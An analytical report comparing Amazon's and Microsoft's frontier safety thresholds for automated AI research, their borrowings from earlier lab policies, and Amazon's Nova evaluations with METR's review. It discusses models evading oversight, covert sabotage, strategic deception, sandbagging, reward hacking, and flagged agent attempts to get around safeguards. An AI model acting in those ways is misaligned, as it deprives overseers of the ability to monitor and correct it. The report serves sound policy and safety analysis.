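After adding safeguards, Microsoft evaluates the model again. The results of both rounds go to the Executive Officers responsible for its AI governance program, or to their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation has to make a three-part case:

- The safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium.
- The model's marginal benefits outweigh the risk that remains.
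- The safeguards and documentation allow secure and trustworthy deployment.

The officers make the final decision. They must also judge whether the staff who made the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model can do, which gives the officers a reason to question weak tests instead of just reading the conclusion.

Weighing benefits against risks leaves a lot of room for judgement, and Microsoft does not say how much risk a given benefit could justify. This gap is common, as Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. Microsoft also requires a low or medium rating, so a large expected benefit should not be enough to get a high-risk model approved.

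Microsoft's framework does not name the Executive Officers. The company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the Responsible AI Council, which is at the top of its wider AI program. The transparency report says the council holds quarterly oversight meetings, but does not say whether its members approve frontier models. The Executive Officers can delegate, so someone less senior may make the decision.

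The officers decide on deployment, a term that Microsoft's framework does not define. The term may include internal use, because Microsoft's general AI policy has a chapter on deploying other companies' applications "for internal and external use". If so, Microsoft would need the officers' approval before giving its engineers a highly autonomous model. But the framework never explicitly requires approval for internal use, and its examples mostly concern customers and general availability.

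Microsoft goes further by promising to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until its safeguards can handle the risk. It repeated this promise in its April 2025 report to the OECD. Because the promise covers development, it also applies to unreleased models. If such a model could automate the whole pipeline and Microsoft could not bring its rating down to medium, Microsoft would have to pause development, even if it had no plans to sell the model.

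Microsoft does not say whether the pause would cover only the model in question or also its successors. If it covered only the existing model, researchers could leave that model unchanged and use it to build the next one. A pause meant to address automated AI research would have to cover this use as well, and the words "development and deployment" are broad enough to include it. Microsoft also does not say who would order a pause or set a test for when a risk has become impossible to mitigate.

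The 2025 edition contains the same promise. Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% for its policy on halting development, and no company scored above 50%.

### Publication, audit and staff reports

Microsoft promises to publish a model's risk classification, along with information about its capabilities, limitations and evaluations. Readers could then see whether Microsoft had rated a model's autonomy as medium or high. Microsoft may leave out details that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive. It sets no deadline for publication and does not say whether it would publish anything about a model it used only internally.

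Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 50% for internal audit, the highest score of the twelve companies, seven of which scored zero. They gave it 10% for external auditors.

Microsoft encourages employees to report concerns about the framework, lets them do so anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It has also updated its whistleblower policy in the past year, partly to address concerns about AI. These channels could matter more for AI research than for the other categories, because if Microsoft were using an unreleased model to automate its research, its staff might be the only people who knew.

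## How closely the wording follows earlier lab policies

Microsoft's critical level for advanced autonomy repeats thirteen words in a row from a policy that Google DeepMind published nine months earlier, and Microsoft's rating system closely follows OpenAI's. Amazon's threshold is harder to trace because it shares ideas and short phrases with several earlier texts, but no long passage with any of them.

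### The thresholds that came first

By February 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a threshold for AI research. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the oldest of these, AI research came under "model autonomy", a category that also covered a model's ability to copy itself and acquire resources. A model reached the high level if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine learning tasks in a real production codebase, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. It reached the critical level if it could do any one of these things:

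- survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal human instruction
- get its own weights past the security then in place
- do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computing power

OpenAI warned that a fully autonomous AI researcher could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

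In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced a separate category for AI research, with two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the higher level if it could fully automate research at a fraction of the cost of human researchers. Google DeepMind thought this might allow "hyperbolic growth" in AI capabilities, which is faster than exponential growth because the percentage rate keeps rising. Self-replication belonged to a different category, autonomy.

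Google DeepMind (2025) revised both levels on 4 February 2025, four days before the date on Microsoft's framework. The example for the lower level became a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. The higher level now required full automation "at a competitive cost" relative to people who use AI tools. Google DeepMind also removed the autonomy category and the reference to hyperbolic growth, and added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control.

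Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 15 October 2024, had one threshold for models that could either fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Anthropic would require stronger safeguards for a model that reached it. Effective scaling means growth in the computing power used for training, after allowing for better algorithms. Anthropic counted acceleration as dramatic if two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, happened in one year.

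### The phrases side by side

Three other texts are also relevant to the wording. Magic, a start-up that planned to deploy frontier coding models, had a threshold for AI research in its 2024 policy, which METR quotes. The US National Security Memorandum of October 2024 includes a call to test for automated AI development. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fill-in-the-blanks template for companies whose models are behind the best available. The template is undated, but it cites work from December 2024 and lists no models from 2025, so METR probably wrote it within a few months of Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks.

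| Subject | Earlier text | Amazon or Microsoft, February 2025 | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | Google DeepMind, 2024: "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs" | Microsoft uses the same thirteen words | Exact |
| Result of full automation | Google DeepMind, 2024: "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities" | Microsoft: "majorly accelerating AI R&D" | Milder |
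| Risk levels | OpenAI: low, medium, high, critical | Microsoft: low, medium, high, critical | Exact |
| Ratings | OpenAI: "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" | Microsoft: "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" | Exact |
| Rule for deployment | OpenAI: a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below | Microsoft: "low or medium" after mitigation | Same rule |
| Strictest security | Google DeepMind, 2024: "hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | Microsoft: "hardened tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging" | One comma apart |
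| Elicitation | METR's template: "whatever tools and plugins will maximize its odds of success" | Microsoft: "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance" | Near-exact |
| Name of the category | METR's template: "Automated AI R&D" | Amazon: "Automated AI R&D" | Exact |
| Replacing people | Magic: "effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers" | Amazon: "replacing human researchers" | Loose |
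| What the system produces | US memorandum: "development and deployment of other models" with dangerous capabilities | Amazon: "research, development, and deployment of frontier models that will pose severe risk" | Close |

### What Microsoft took

The match with Google DeepMind's wording on full automation is too long and specific to be a coincidence, and the security wording is also similar. Google DeepMind planned to stop anyone outside "the core research team" from accessing raw models on their own, and Microsoft limits access to weights "other than for core research". Microsoft's exemption for researchers therefore probably comes from Google DeepMind too.

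Microsoft reproduced a version of the threshold that Google DeepMind had replaced four days earlier, probably too late for Microsoft to consider the change. Google DeepMind's new wording, "a competitive cost", is easier to meet than Microsoft's "a fraction of human labor costs". A model that did all the research at the same cost as the human staff would reach Google DeepMind's revised level but, on a literal reading, not Microsoft's.

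Microsoft's framework borrows from OpenAI's mainly in structure. Both use risk levels from "low" to "critical", which is weak evidence of borrowing because that scale is common in risk management. But both companies also rate a model before and after safeguards and allow deployment only if the later rating is medium or lower. Their weapons levels are also similar, with medium describing help for an existing expert with a known threat and critical referring to a "highly dangerous novel threat". Microsoft's drafters very likely consulted OpenAI's text, or long excerpts from it, as they wrote.

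For advanced autonomy, Microsoft wrote its own descriptions of the lower levels. It replaced the machine learning work in OpenAI's "high" level with several days of general work or expert coding, so AI research appears only at the top of Microsoft's scale.

Microsoft also adopted OpenAI's rule for deployment but not its accompanying rule for development. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact" and development as work to enhance the technology. If a model was still critical after safeguards, OpenAI would not develop it further except to make it safer. It also wanted dependable evidence that such a model would not begin critical-risk tasks without explicit instructions. These development requirements would have covered a model that automated research inside the company. Microsoft's nearest equivalent is its general promise to pause development.

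OpenAI's framework also helps explain why safeguards in Microsoft's seem able to lower an autonomy rating only by making the model less capable. OpenAI included a made-up scorecard to show how its ratings would work. In it, a model could chain actions together and acquire resources before safeguards but failed at both afterwards, so its autonomy rating fell from medium to low. Removing these abilities is reasonable for a chatbot that nobody needs to act alone. But it suits Microsoft's high level badly, because customers would buy a model at that level for its ability to work alone for days.

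### What Amazon took

Among the earlier thresholds, Magic's is worded most like Amazon's "replacing human researchers", but the match is weak evidence of borrowing because anyone describing full automation might write about replacing researchers. Amazon's threshold is also stricter, since it requires a model to replace researchers and automate the whole process. Magic and Anthropic treated replacing researchers and accelerating progress as alternatives, so a model could reach either company's threshold through acceleration alone.

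The rest of Amazon's threshold resembles the US memorandum more than any company's policy. Both combine "development and deployment", and both cover automation that produces models with dangerous abilities, including in weapons and cyber operations. The resemblance may explain why Amazon, oddly, requires that a model automate deployment too. Deployment fits better in the memorandum, which was about national security, because putting a malicious model to use is part of the threat.

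Google DeepMind had also connected automated research with other dangerous capabilities. In 2024 it wrote that faster AI development could increase harm from misuse if models by then had the abilities described in its other categories. Amazon put this connection in its threshold, whereas Google DeepMind put it in the rationale beside the threshold, so DeepMind's evaluators did not have to consider what a model's successors would be able to do.

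The category's name may come from METR's template. The template's definition covers the automated development of "AI with hazardous capabilities", much as Amazon's does. But METR adds that automation could "outpace safety and alignment measures", which is the argument from oversight. If Amazon's drafters worked from the template, they left this argument out.

Amazon's term "Critical Capability Threshold" looks like a blend of Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Level" and Anthropic's "Capability Threshold". Each of Amazon's thresholds begins "AI at this level", even though Amazon has only one level per category. The phrase fits Google DeepMind's term better, which suggests that an earlier draft used that term or that the drafters had Google DeepMind's table in mind.

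### What both companies left out

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a trigger for AI research that a model could reach before it could fully automate that research. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft adopted one. This is the most important omission, although Microsoft's high level partly makes up for it by including coding ability.

Both companies also dropped any mention of runaway growth. "Accelerating" is more cautious than "hyperbolic growth" or "intelligence explosion", and a company can prepare for faster research without endorsing a forecast about how far it will go. But the softer wording makes the risk look more ordinary. A reader of Amazon's framework would learn that dangerous models might arrive sooner, but not that OpenAI thought a burst of progress could exceed people's ability to anticipate and react to it.

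Leaving out self-replication is easier to defend, because self-replication is a different ability from research. Google DeepMind removed its self-replication threshold the same week Microsoft published its framework.

Amazon's and Microsoft's omission of internal use is harder to justify. In 2024, Google DeepMind's stricter deployment safeguards included automated monitoring of large-scale internal deployments and, at the highest level, "highly restricted and monitored internal use". The company had not yet decided which thresholds would require which safeguards, so these were only options. METR's template goes further on automated AI research, with two requirements that Amazon and Microsoft did not adopt. Before internally using a model that can automate AI research, a company would have to publish a plan for keeping alignment techniques in step with capabilities. It would also have to make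 a safety case, a structured argument that the model would not cause unacceptable outcomes such as sabotaging safety research.

### How the wording could have travelled

Direct copying is the simplest explanation for Microsoft's text, since the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies were public. Microsoft's drafters may not have needed the originals, because they could have found much of the established wording in METR's August 2024 comparison, which included excerpts from the OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic policies.

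Microsoft also had a closer connection to OpenAI. Its staff could have learned how OpenAI rated models through the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft did not publish the thresholds behind the board's reviews, so outsiders cannot compare them with its framework.

METR had contact with several of the companies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023, disclosed that METR had been consulting with several parties on such policies. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise in 2024, and Amazon thanked it for feedback in 2025. METR may have suggested the automated AI research category to Amazon, commented on wording Amazon had already chosen, or focused on something else.

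Microsoft does not name METR, yet its framework has more in common with METR's template than Amazon's does. Besides the wording on tools and plugins, both texts:

- call for security against most cybercrime groups and insider threats
- require a "good faith" attempt to determine a model's capabilities
- repeat capability assessments at least every six months to keep up with improvements made after training
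- promise to publish updates to the policy at the same time as adopting them

These similarities suggest either that Microsoft used METR's template or that both drew on an older text. The template is undated, so METR could also have borrowed from Microsoft, but this is less likely. METR wrote the template for companies to adapt, and it would be odd to base one on a single company's finished policy without saying so. METR might have been among the unnamed "external experts" whom Microsoft credits, but the wording can't establish that. In *Published company policies*, METR describes its drafts as illustrative, not as recommendations, and offers to talk to companies that are considering a policy.

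The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Amazon and Microsoft both belong, seems to have influenced their testing procedures more than their thresholds. Amazon's February 2025 framework cites a Forum brief on types of safety evaluation when it explains uplift studies and safeguards evaluations, but not for its AI research threshold. Microsoft refers to the Forum's work on security and safeguards. The Forum's brief on the components of safety frameworks is a more likely source for a policy's overall structure, but METR lists it without a date, and neither company cites it for thresholds.

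The thirteen words that Microsoft's critical level shares with Google DeepMind's policy are a long and unusual enough passage to show that the two texts have a common source. The match doesn't show whether the words came from Google DeepMind's policy directly, from METR's excerpts or from an adviser, or whether Microsoft accepted Google DeepMind's reasons. The passage also has a different effect in each policy, because Google DeepMind's had a lower level for AI research and Microsoft's did not.

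Shared wording makes policies easier to compare, and a company new to the subject has good reason to start from thresholds that other labs have already thought about. But the company may also copy those labs' mistakes, and keep them after the labs have corrected them.

### How the earlier labs rewrote their thresholds

OpenAI replaced its scale in April 2025, two months after Microsoft published a framework based on it. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), the company dropped the low and medium levels to focus on whether a model reaches high or critical. It also gave AI self-improvement its own category and moved self-replication to a list of areas for further research.

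According to METR, a model now reaches OpenAI's high level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The critical level is full automation of AI research. OpenAI would recognize this by either an AI agent better than human research scientists or a new generation of models produced in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

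Two of OpenAI's other changes address weaknesses that remain in Microsoft's framework. OpenAI no longer requires safeguards to lower a model's rating to medium. It now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so a model can remain highly capable and still be safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during the development of a critical model "irrespective of deployment plans", even if the company never intends to sell it.

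Google DeepMind has moved further from the phrase that Microsoft borrowed. In its third version, from September 2025, the higher level refers to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The lower level applies once a model "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Google DeepMind also moved AI research from its list of misuse thresholds to a separate group, though it still defines the risk in terms of misuse. The April revision, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds "Tracked Capability Levels" that trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of the changes.

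By May 2025, Anthropic had split its threshold into a lower level for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. That April, it clarified the new AI research threshold because readers could not tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, defines the threshold by capabilities. A model reaches it if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and AI research automation is a plausible cause of much of that doubling. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. A model also reaches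 the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

Anthropic has raised one of its thresholds from automating the work of a single junior researcher to automating that of the entire research staff. This is closer to Amazon's wording, "replacing human researchers". Unlike Amazon, Anthropic plans measures for internal use at this threshold. These include logging all critical AI development activities and using AI to check the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also recommends that developers restrict what even their chief executives can do with such models, though it does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

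All three companies now have a threshold based on how much AI has sped up progress. A company using such a threshold may confirm the acceleration only after months of it, a drawback OpenAI acknowledges by calling its version a "lagging indicator." But these thresholds can detect a dangerous pace even if people still do some of the work, and no one has to decide when a research process has become fully automated.

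Amazon and Microsoft have not made similar changes. Microsoft kept its four levels and the thirteen borrowed words in its February 2026 edition, and Amazon has not published a new version of its framework. If a model doubled the rate of AI progress while human researchers still did a tenth of the work, it could reach Anthropic's threshold without reaching Amazon's threshold or Microsoft's critical level.

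## Amazon's tests of Nova Premier and Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon has published test results for automated AI research twice, for Nova Premier in July 2025 and for Nova 2.0 Lite in January 2026. Both times it concluded that the model was below the threshold, and METR agreed. These conclusions are unsurprising, since both models struggled with engineering tasks that a skilled person can usually make progress on in a day.

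In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and other Amazon researchers (2025) raise a concern about oversight that Amazon's framework omits. They warn that models able to run their own experiments could set off cycles in which each model improves the next "with minimal human oversight", and that such cycles could allow covert sabotage if the models' aims were wrong. They present the threshold as a response to these hazards. The same passage appears in the Nova 2.0 Lite report.

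### RE-Bench

For both models, Amazon relied mainly on RE-Bench, a benchmark that METR built to compare AI agents with human experts at AI research engineering. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes seven open-ended tasks, such as making a program run faster or reducing a model's errors. The agent starts with working code and tries to improve the result as much as it can in the time allowed. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, but an exceptional attempt can score above 1.

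For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

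A RE-Bench result means little without the time budget. Amazon mentions a "constrained compute budget" for each task but doesn't say how many hours its models had or how many attempts they made, so readers cannot tell how either Nova model compares with humans.

### Nova Premier's three tasks

Amazon ran RE-Bench on Nova Premier, then its most capable model, and on the older Nova Pro. Krishna and colleagues describe three of Premier's attempts, which they chose for their clear signals about its ability to do research alone. They give no RE-Bench results for Nova Pro.

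One RE-Bench task was to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The agent had to restore the model's ability to predict text without harming the rest of it. Premier traced the fault to the right part of the model. It first assumed the wrong dimensions, then used the error messages to correct them from 768 numbers per token to 1,600 and from 12 layers to 13. It rebuilt the model with new embeddings and copied over the undamaged parts. But Premier submitted its work without testing all of it, and the scoring program crashed on a missing configuration entry, so the attempt got no valid score.

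In another task, Premier had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model on four H100 chips, while keeping the result numerically equivalent. It doubled the batch size (the number of examples the model processes between updates) from 16 to 32, switched to a faster, less precise number format, cut the number of processes loading data, and turned off validation. Amazon does not report whether this attempt succeeded. It may not have, because changing the batch size or the number format can change the trained model. Nova 2.0 Lite later failed the equivalence check after a similar change to the batch size.

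The third task involved a masked language model, which fills in missing words, and allowed only a short list of basic operations. Premier found the forbidden components and replaced them. Its first run crashed because the names of the saved weights no longer matched the new code, but after two more rounds of corrections the model loaded and ran through the scoring program. The model's loss, a measure of error, was about 7.84. In the usual units, this means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,500.

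Amazon calls this loss "consistent with the pretrained baseline", meaning that Premier made the code comply with the rules but did not improve the model. If the baseline was also RE-Bench's starting solution, the attempt would score about zero.

Amazon describes these attempts generously. It writes that Premier "prioritized rapid iteration over exhaustive debugging" on the embedding task, where the model's submission did not work.

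### Simulations with several agents

Amazon also put several copies of Premier into simulated research projects. In each round, a separate AI agent generated a scenario in a field such as cybersecurity, data science or systems design. The copies had to cooperate or compete towards a research goal, with realistic tools, different roles and only part of the relevant information. A panel of judge models rated their behaviour from −2 (clearly unsafe) to +2 (clearly safe), checking for problems such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards.

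| Share flagged for review | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent instances | 17.4% | 32.2% |
| Scenarios | 33% | 56% |

A difference this large over 100 rounds is unlikely to be due to chance. Amazon attributes it to Premier's ability to handle more complex interactions, which give it more opportunities to do something the judges would flag. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if Premier were more willing to break rules. Amazon doesn't report a comparison of the two models on interactions of similar complexity, which would have helped to separate these explanations. It also gives no examples of flagged behaviour.

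After reviewing the flagged cases, Amazon concluded that none of the behaviour crossed its thresholds. This offers limited reassurance about AI research, because that threshold concerns what a model is able to do, and the judges were rating how safely it behaved. A model could automate all of Amazon's research without being flagged, and frequent flags wouldn't mean that a model was good at research. The simulations are more relevant to whether Amazon could trust such a model to work with little supervision, and the increase from Nova Pro to Premier is a bad sign in that respect.

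### METR's review of Nova Premier

METR read the full transcripts of six RE-Bench tasks and logs from the simulations. It re-scored Premier's submissions by hand after removing errors caused by the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Even so, METR found that every solution either did not work or fell well short of the reference.

METR also saw no sign that refusals were masking Premier's abilities. It thought further runs would almost certainly support the same conclusion, and that better prompts or modest fine-tuning were unlikely to change it. It advised Amazon to retest periodically as the model's weights changed.

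This review is stronger evidence than Amazon's own account of three tasks, but METR worked from material Amazon had supplied, and Krishna and colleagues paraphrase METR's findings without publishing the new scores. METR had also designed the benchmark and given feedback on Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, so most of the outside scrutiny in this category came from one organisation, though a well-qualified one.

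In the simulations, METR looked for early signs of sabotage, strategic deception and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) and found none. The judge models had flagged more than half of the scenarios, presumably for other behaviour, such as careless use of tools.

METR had a reservation about this part of the evidence because Amazon had left its runtime policy filters on. It recommended repeating some of the probes with safeguards disabled, to rule out results that looked like "sandbagging", or performing below one's real ability. If a filter stops an answer, evaluators can't tell from the log what the model would otherwise have done. In Amazon's cyber tests, filters had already stopped Premier before it could finish an attack on one challenge. Testing through filters is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's promise to look for the outer bounds of a model's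 capabilities.

### Nova 2.0 Lite's attempts

Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) described the newer model's attempts at the same three tasks. Despite its name, Nova 2.0 Lite was one of the most capable reasoning models in its series.

On the embedding task, Nova 2.0 Lite identified that the damaged model and the smaller reference model used different names for the embedding table. It then copied the table from one to the other without checking the sizes, which did not match. The copy failed, and Nova 2.0 Lite did not debug the problem. Nova Premier had at least worked out the correct dimensions.

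Nova 2.0 Lite did better on the training script. Its first attempts to raise the batch size changed the final weights too much to pass the equivalence check, but it found a valid solution by trial and error. Amazon does not say how much faster the script ran.

On the restricted language model task, it tried a series of designs, adding layers and shortcuts between them, and scored each one. But it treated the task as a search for the best design and left out the training needed for a valid submission.

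Nova 2.0 Lite seems to have made less progress than Premier on two of the three tasks, even though Amazon describes "measurable capability gains" over the previous Nova generation. This is weak evidence that Lite is less capable at these tasks, since a single attempt can go well or badly by luck. Amazon described the third task in 2025 as adapting a model that already had trained weights, but in 2026 as designing and training one. The later description is closer to METR's original task, so either Amazon changed the test or its first description was inaccurate.

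### What METR relied on the second time

Amazon published METR's own statement on Nova 2.0 Lite. METR believed that the model "does not cross" the threshold, based mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and standard benchmark scores that Amazon had shared. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation.

The most interesting item was an upper limit on the delay between Amazon's internal use of the model and its public release. If a company's engineers had used a model for a year before launch, an evaluation at launch would come a year too late to warn of risks from that use. With a shorter delay, there is less time for internal use to cause harm before the evaluation, and the released model is a better guide to what the company has been using internally.

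METR wrote that this extra information made it more confident that Amazon's results did not "severely underestimate its current risks from automated AI R&D". That wording still allows for a smaller underestimate, which is acceptable when a model is this far from replacing a research staff but would be less so if the model were close to the threshold.

Amazon went beyond its framework by giving METR this limit, but it has not published the figure. Outsiders also cannot use a limit for Nova 2.0 Lite to work out how long Amazon's staff might use a later model before release.

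### How the two reports compare

| | Nova Premier, July 2025 | Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench tasks described | Three | Three, under the same names |
| Overall RE-Bench score | None | None |
| Simulations with several agents | 100 rounds | No results |
| METR's conclusion | Amazon's paraphrase | METR's own words |
| Evidence about elicitation | METR's view that more would not help much | Information shared with METR but not published |
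| Delay from internal use to release | Not mentioned | Upper limit shared with METR but not published |

The largest omission from the second report is the simulations. Krishna and colleagues mention "multi-agent stress tests" in their introduction, in a passage that closely follows the earlier report, but give no results from any. Readers cannot tell whether the increase in flagged behaviour from Nova Pro to Premier continued in the next generation. Amazon also does not mention repeating any probes with safeguards off, which METR had advised. It may have done so privately, perhaps as part of the information on elicitation.

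The main improvement is METR's published statement, which lets readers see what METR concluded and on what evidence without relying on Amazon's summary. This matters because Amazon writes in both introductions that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release, while METR's statement addresses only the risk from automated AI research and does not endorse the release as a whole.

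For Nova 2.0 Lite, Amazon reports scores on several benchmarks in its other two risk categories, weapons and cyber, but none for AI research. It also describes a study of weapons risks with nearly 800 participants. Amazon says its charts of weapons and cyber knowledge show the model's best result from its three reasoning modes. It does not specify the mode for AI research, although a model that reasons for longer might do better on this kind of task. What Amazon calls the "human-centric" part of the evaluation was, for AI research, METR's review.

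Amazon also treats the results as indicative for Nova Act, a product that automates work in a web browser, because Nova Act runs on a custom version of Nova 2.0 Lite. This is reasonable when the model is so far below the threshold. If the model were closer to it, a version customised to act on its own would need separate tests.

### What the tests can show about full automation

Because Amazon's threshold requires full automation, failing at basic parts of AI research is good evidence that a model is below it. A system that submits a repaired model without checking that it loads, or forgets to train a model before submitting it, cannot fully automate AI research. This inference could fail mainly if the tests didn't bring out the system's full abilities, and METR examined that possibility both times.

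Amazon could conclude much less from a high score. RE-Bench gives the agent a defined problem, starting code and a clear measure of success. People developing a frontier model have to choose which problems to work on, plan training runs that last for weeks, and notice when a promising result is misleading. They also have to deploy the finished model, which RE-Bench does not test. The best agents of 2024 had already scored four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but they were far from able to replace those experts.

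Amazon can therefore use RE-Bench only to rule out full automation by weak models. A model could match human experts on all seven tasks and still be well short of Amazon's threshold, and Amazon would then need other evidence to decide how far short.

Amazon has not named a score that would count as crossing the threshold, or one that would prompt closer tests, although Krishna and colleagues write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations". Any RE-Bench score would be hard to defend as the point of full automation, but a lower trigger for closer tests would be easier to defend. Amazon could, for example, promise a deeper evaluation once a model matched the median expert over eight hours. That would also provide some of the early warning that a single threshold lacks.

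Amazon's tests do not quite match its stated aim either. The Premier report describes assessing whether the model could generate research strategies or ideas that might speed up its own development. RE-Bench tests some of this, since the agent must find its own way to a better result, but METR has already chosen the goal. The simulations involved planning research, but the judges rated the safety of the agents' behaviour, not the quality of their plans. A model that produced excellent research ideas but mediocre code could do badly on RE-Bench, and no other test in either report would show how good its ideas were.

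Neither report clarifies the threshold's condition about severe risk. Amazon concluded that Premier could not run research "aimed at developing high-risk dual-use systems", but the three tasks it describes did not involve weapons or hacking. Premier failed at ordinary research engineering, so Amazon never had to consider how dangerous any successors it built might be.

### The Nova line in 2026

In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on further Nova models "as they are made generally available", which does not cover previews. Amazon had introduced Nova 2 Omni as a preview in December 2025, initially for customers of Nova Forge, its service for building customised models, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

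During the July cutbacks, eWeek, citing Business Insider, reported that employees said Premier, Omni and two models for images and video were in "keep the lights on" mode, meaning they were maintained but received less investment. Nova 2 Lite was reportedly still in development. Amazon's cloud business scheduled Premier's end of life for 14 September. If it kept to that date, customers can no longer use the model on Bedrock, and outsiders can't easily repeat the 2025 tests.

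Ergo, the model Amazon concentrated on instead, came from a team under Pieter Abbeel, whom the company put in charge in December 2025. Amazon says Ergo "verifies its work" and stops when a task is complete, the step that Premier missed on the embedding task. Ergo solved 65.4% of the software engineering problems among tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, in an average of 14.3 minutes each. Amazon cannot assume that a model like this would fail RE-Bench as the Nova models did.

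A search on 6 December 2026 found no automated AI research result for Ergo, so Nova 2.0 Lite's is the latest found. Amazon may have tested Ergo but not yet published the results, since the model was only five days old. The January promise covered the Nova family, and Ergo does not have Nova in its name. But the framework applies to Amazon's frontier models, and Amazon calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model".

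METR's 2025 advice is more pressing for Ergo than it was for Premier because users can run Ergo without Amazon's filters, so a test with filters on would miss what they can do with it. METR's view that modest fine-tuning would not change the result applied only to Premier, and *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, inviting people to "fine-tune it, modify it". One advantage of open weights is that outside researchers with enough computing power can run RE-Bench on Ergo and publish the score.

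## Microsoft's 2026 revision and its own MAI models

Amazon has published test results for automated AI research but no new version of its framework. Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026 and has since released several models of its own, but a search on 6 December 2026 found no published autonomy rating for any of them.

In the revision, Microsoft kept the wording of the autonomy levels but changed the list of risks, the rules for choosing which models to test, and the timetable.

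| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Microsoft's stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy levels | Low, medium, high, critical | Same wording | None needed |
| Risk categories | Weapons, cyber, autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation | Update following new laws and the EU code |
| Models to screen | Those aimed at or expected to have frontier capabilities, or pre-trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Those in scope of named laws, plus large fine-tunes | Match the scope of regulations |
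| Deeper assessment, after the first | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile | "Emerging industry standards" |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Regulatory obligations |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days for material revisions | None given separately |

Microsoft explains the revision in a change log at the end of the 2026 edition, describing it as a one-year update after the completion of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, New York's RAISE Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Microsoft does not name the industry standards it followed or argue that any of the changes makes its models safer.

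### Loss of control as a separate risk

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control through "adaptive, deceptive, or self-reinforcing mechanisms", so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Advanced autonomy, by contrast, is about how much work a model can do without help. A model could have either ability without the other. It might run a whole research programme and still stop when told to, or it might be a mediocre researcher but good at hiding its actions from the people monitoring it.

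Rating autonomy separately from loss of control should make the ratings clearer, because evaluators cannot then treat a model's obedience as evidence of low autonomy. It could also give Microsoft a better way to account for limits on a model's permissions. These limits are hard to count in an autonomy rating but bear more directly on loss of control, since a model with no access to the systems that run it is easier to shut down.

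However, the argument from oversight now fits neither category well. If automated research moved faster than testing, each new model might still follow instructions, so none would have escaped control. Microsoft may have had such a case in mind when it wrote "self-reinforcing", but its definition still requires a model that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down. The critical autonomy level refers to accelerating AI research, but only for a model that automates all of it.

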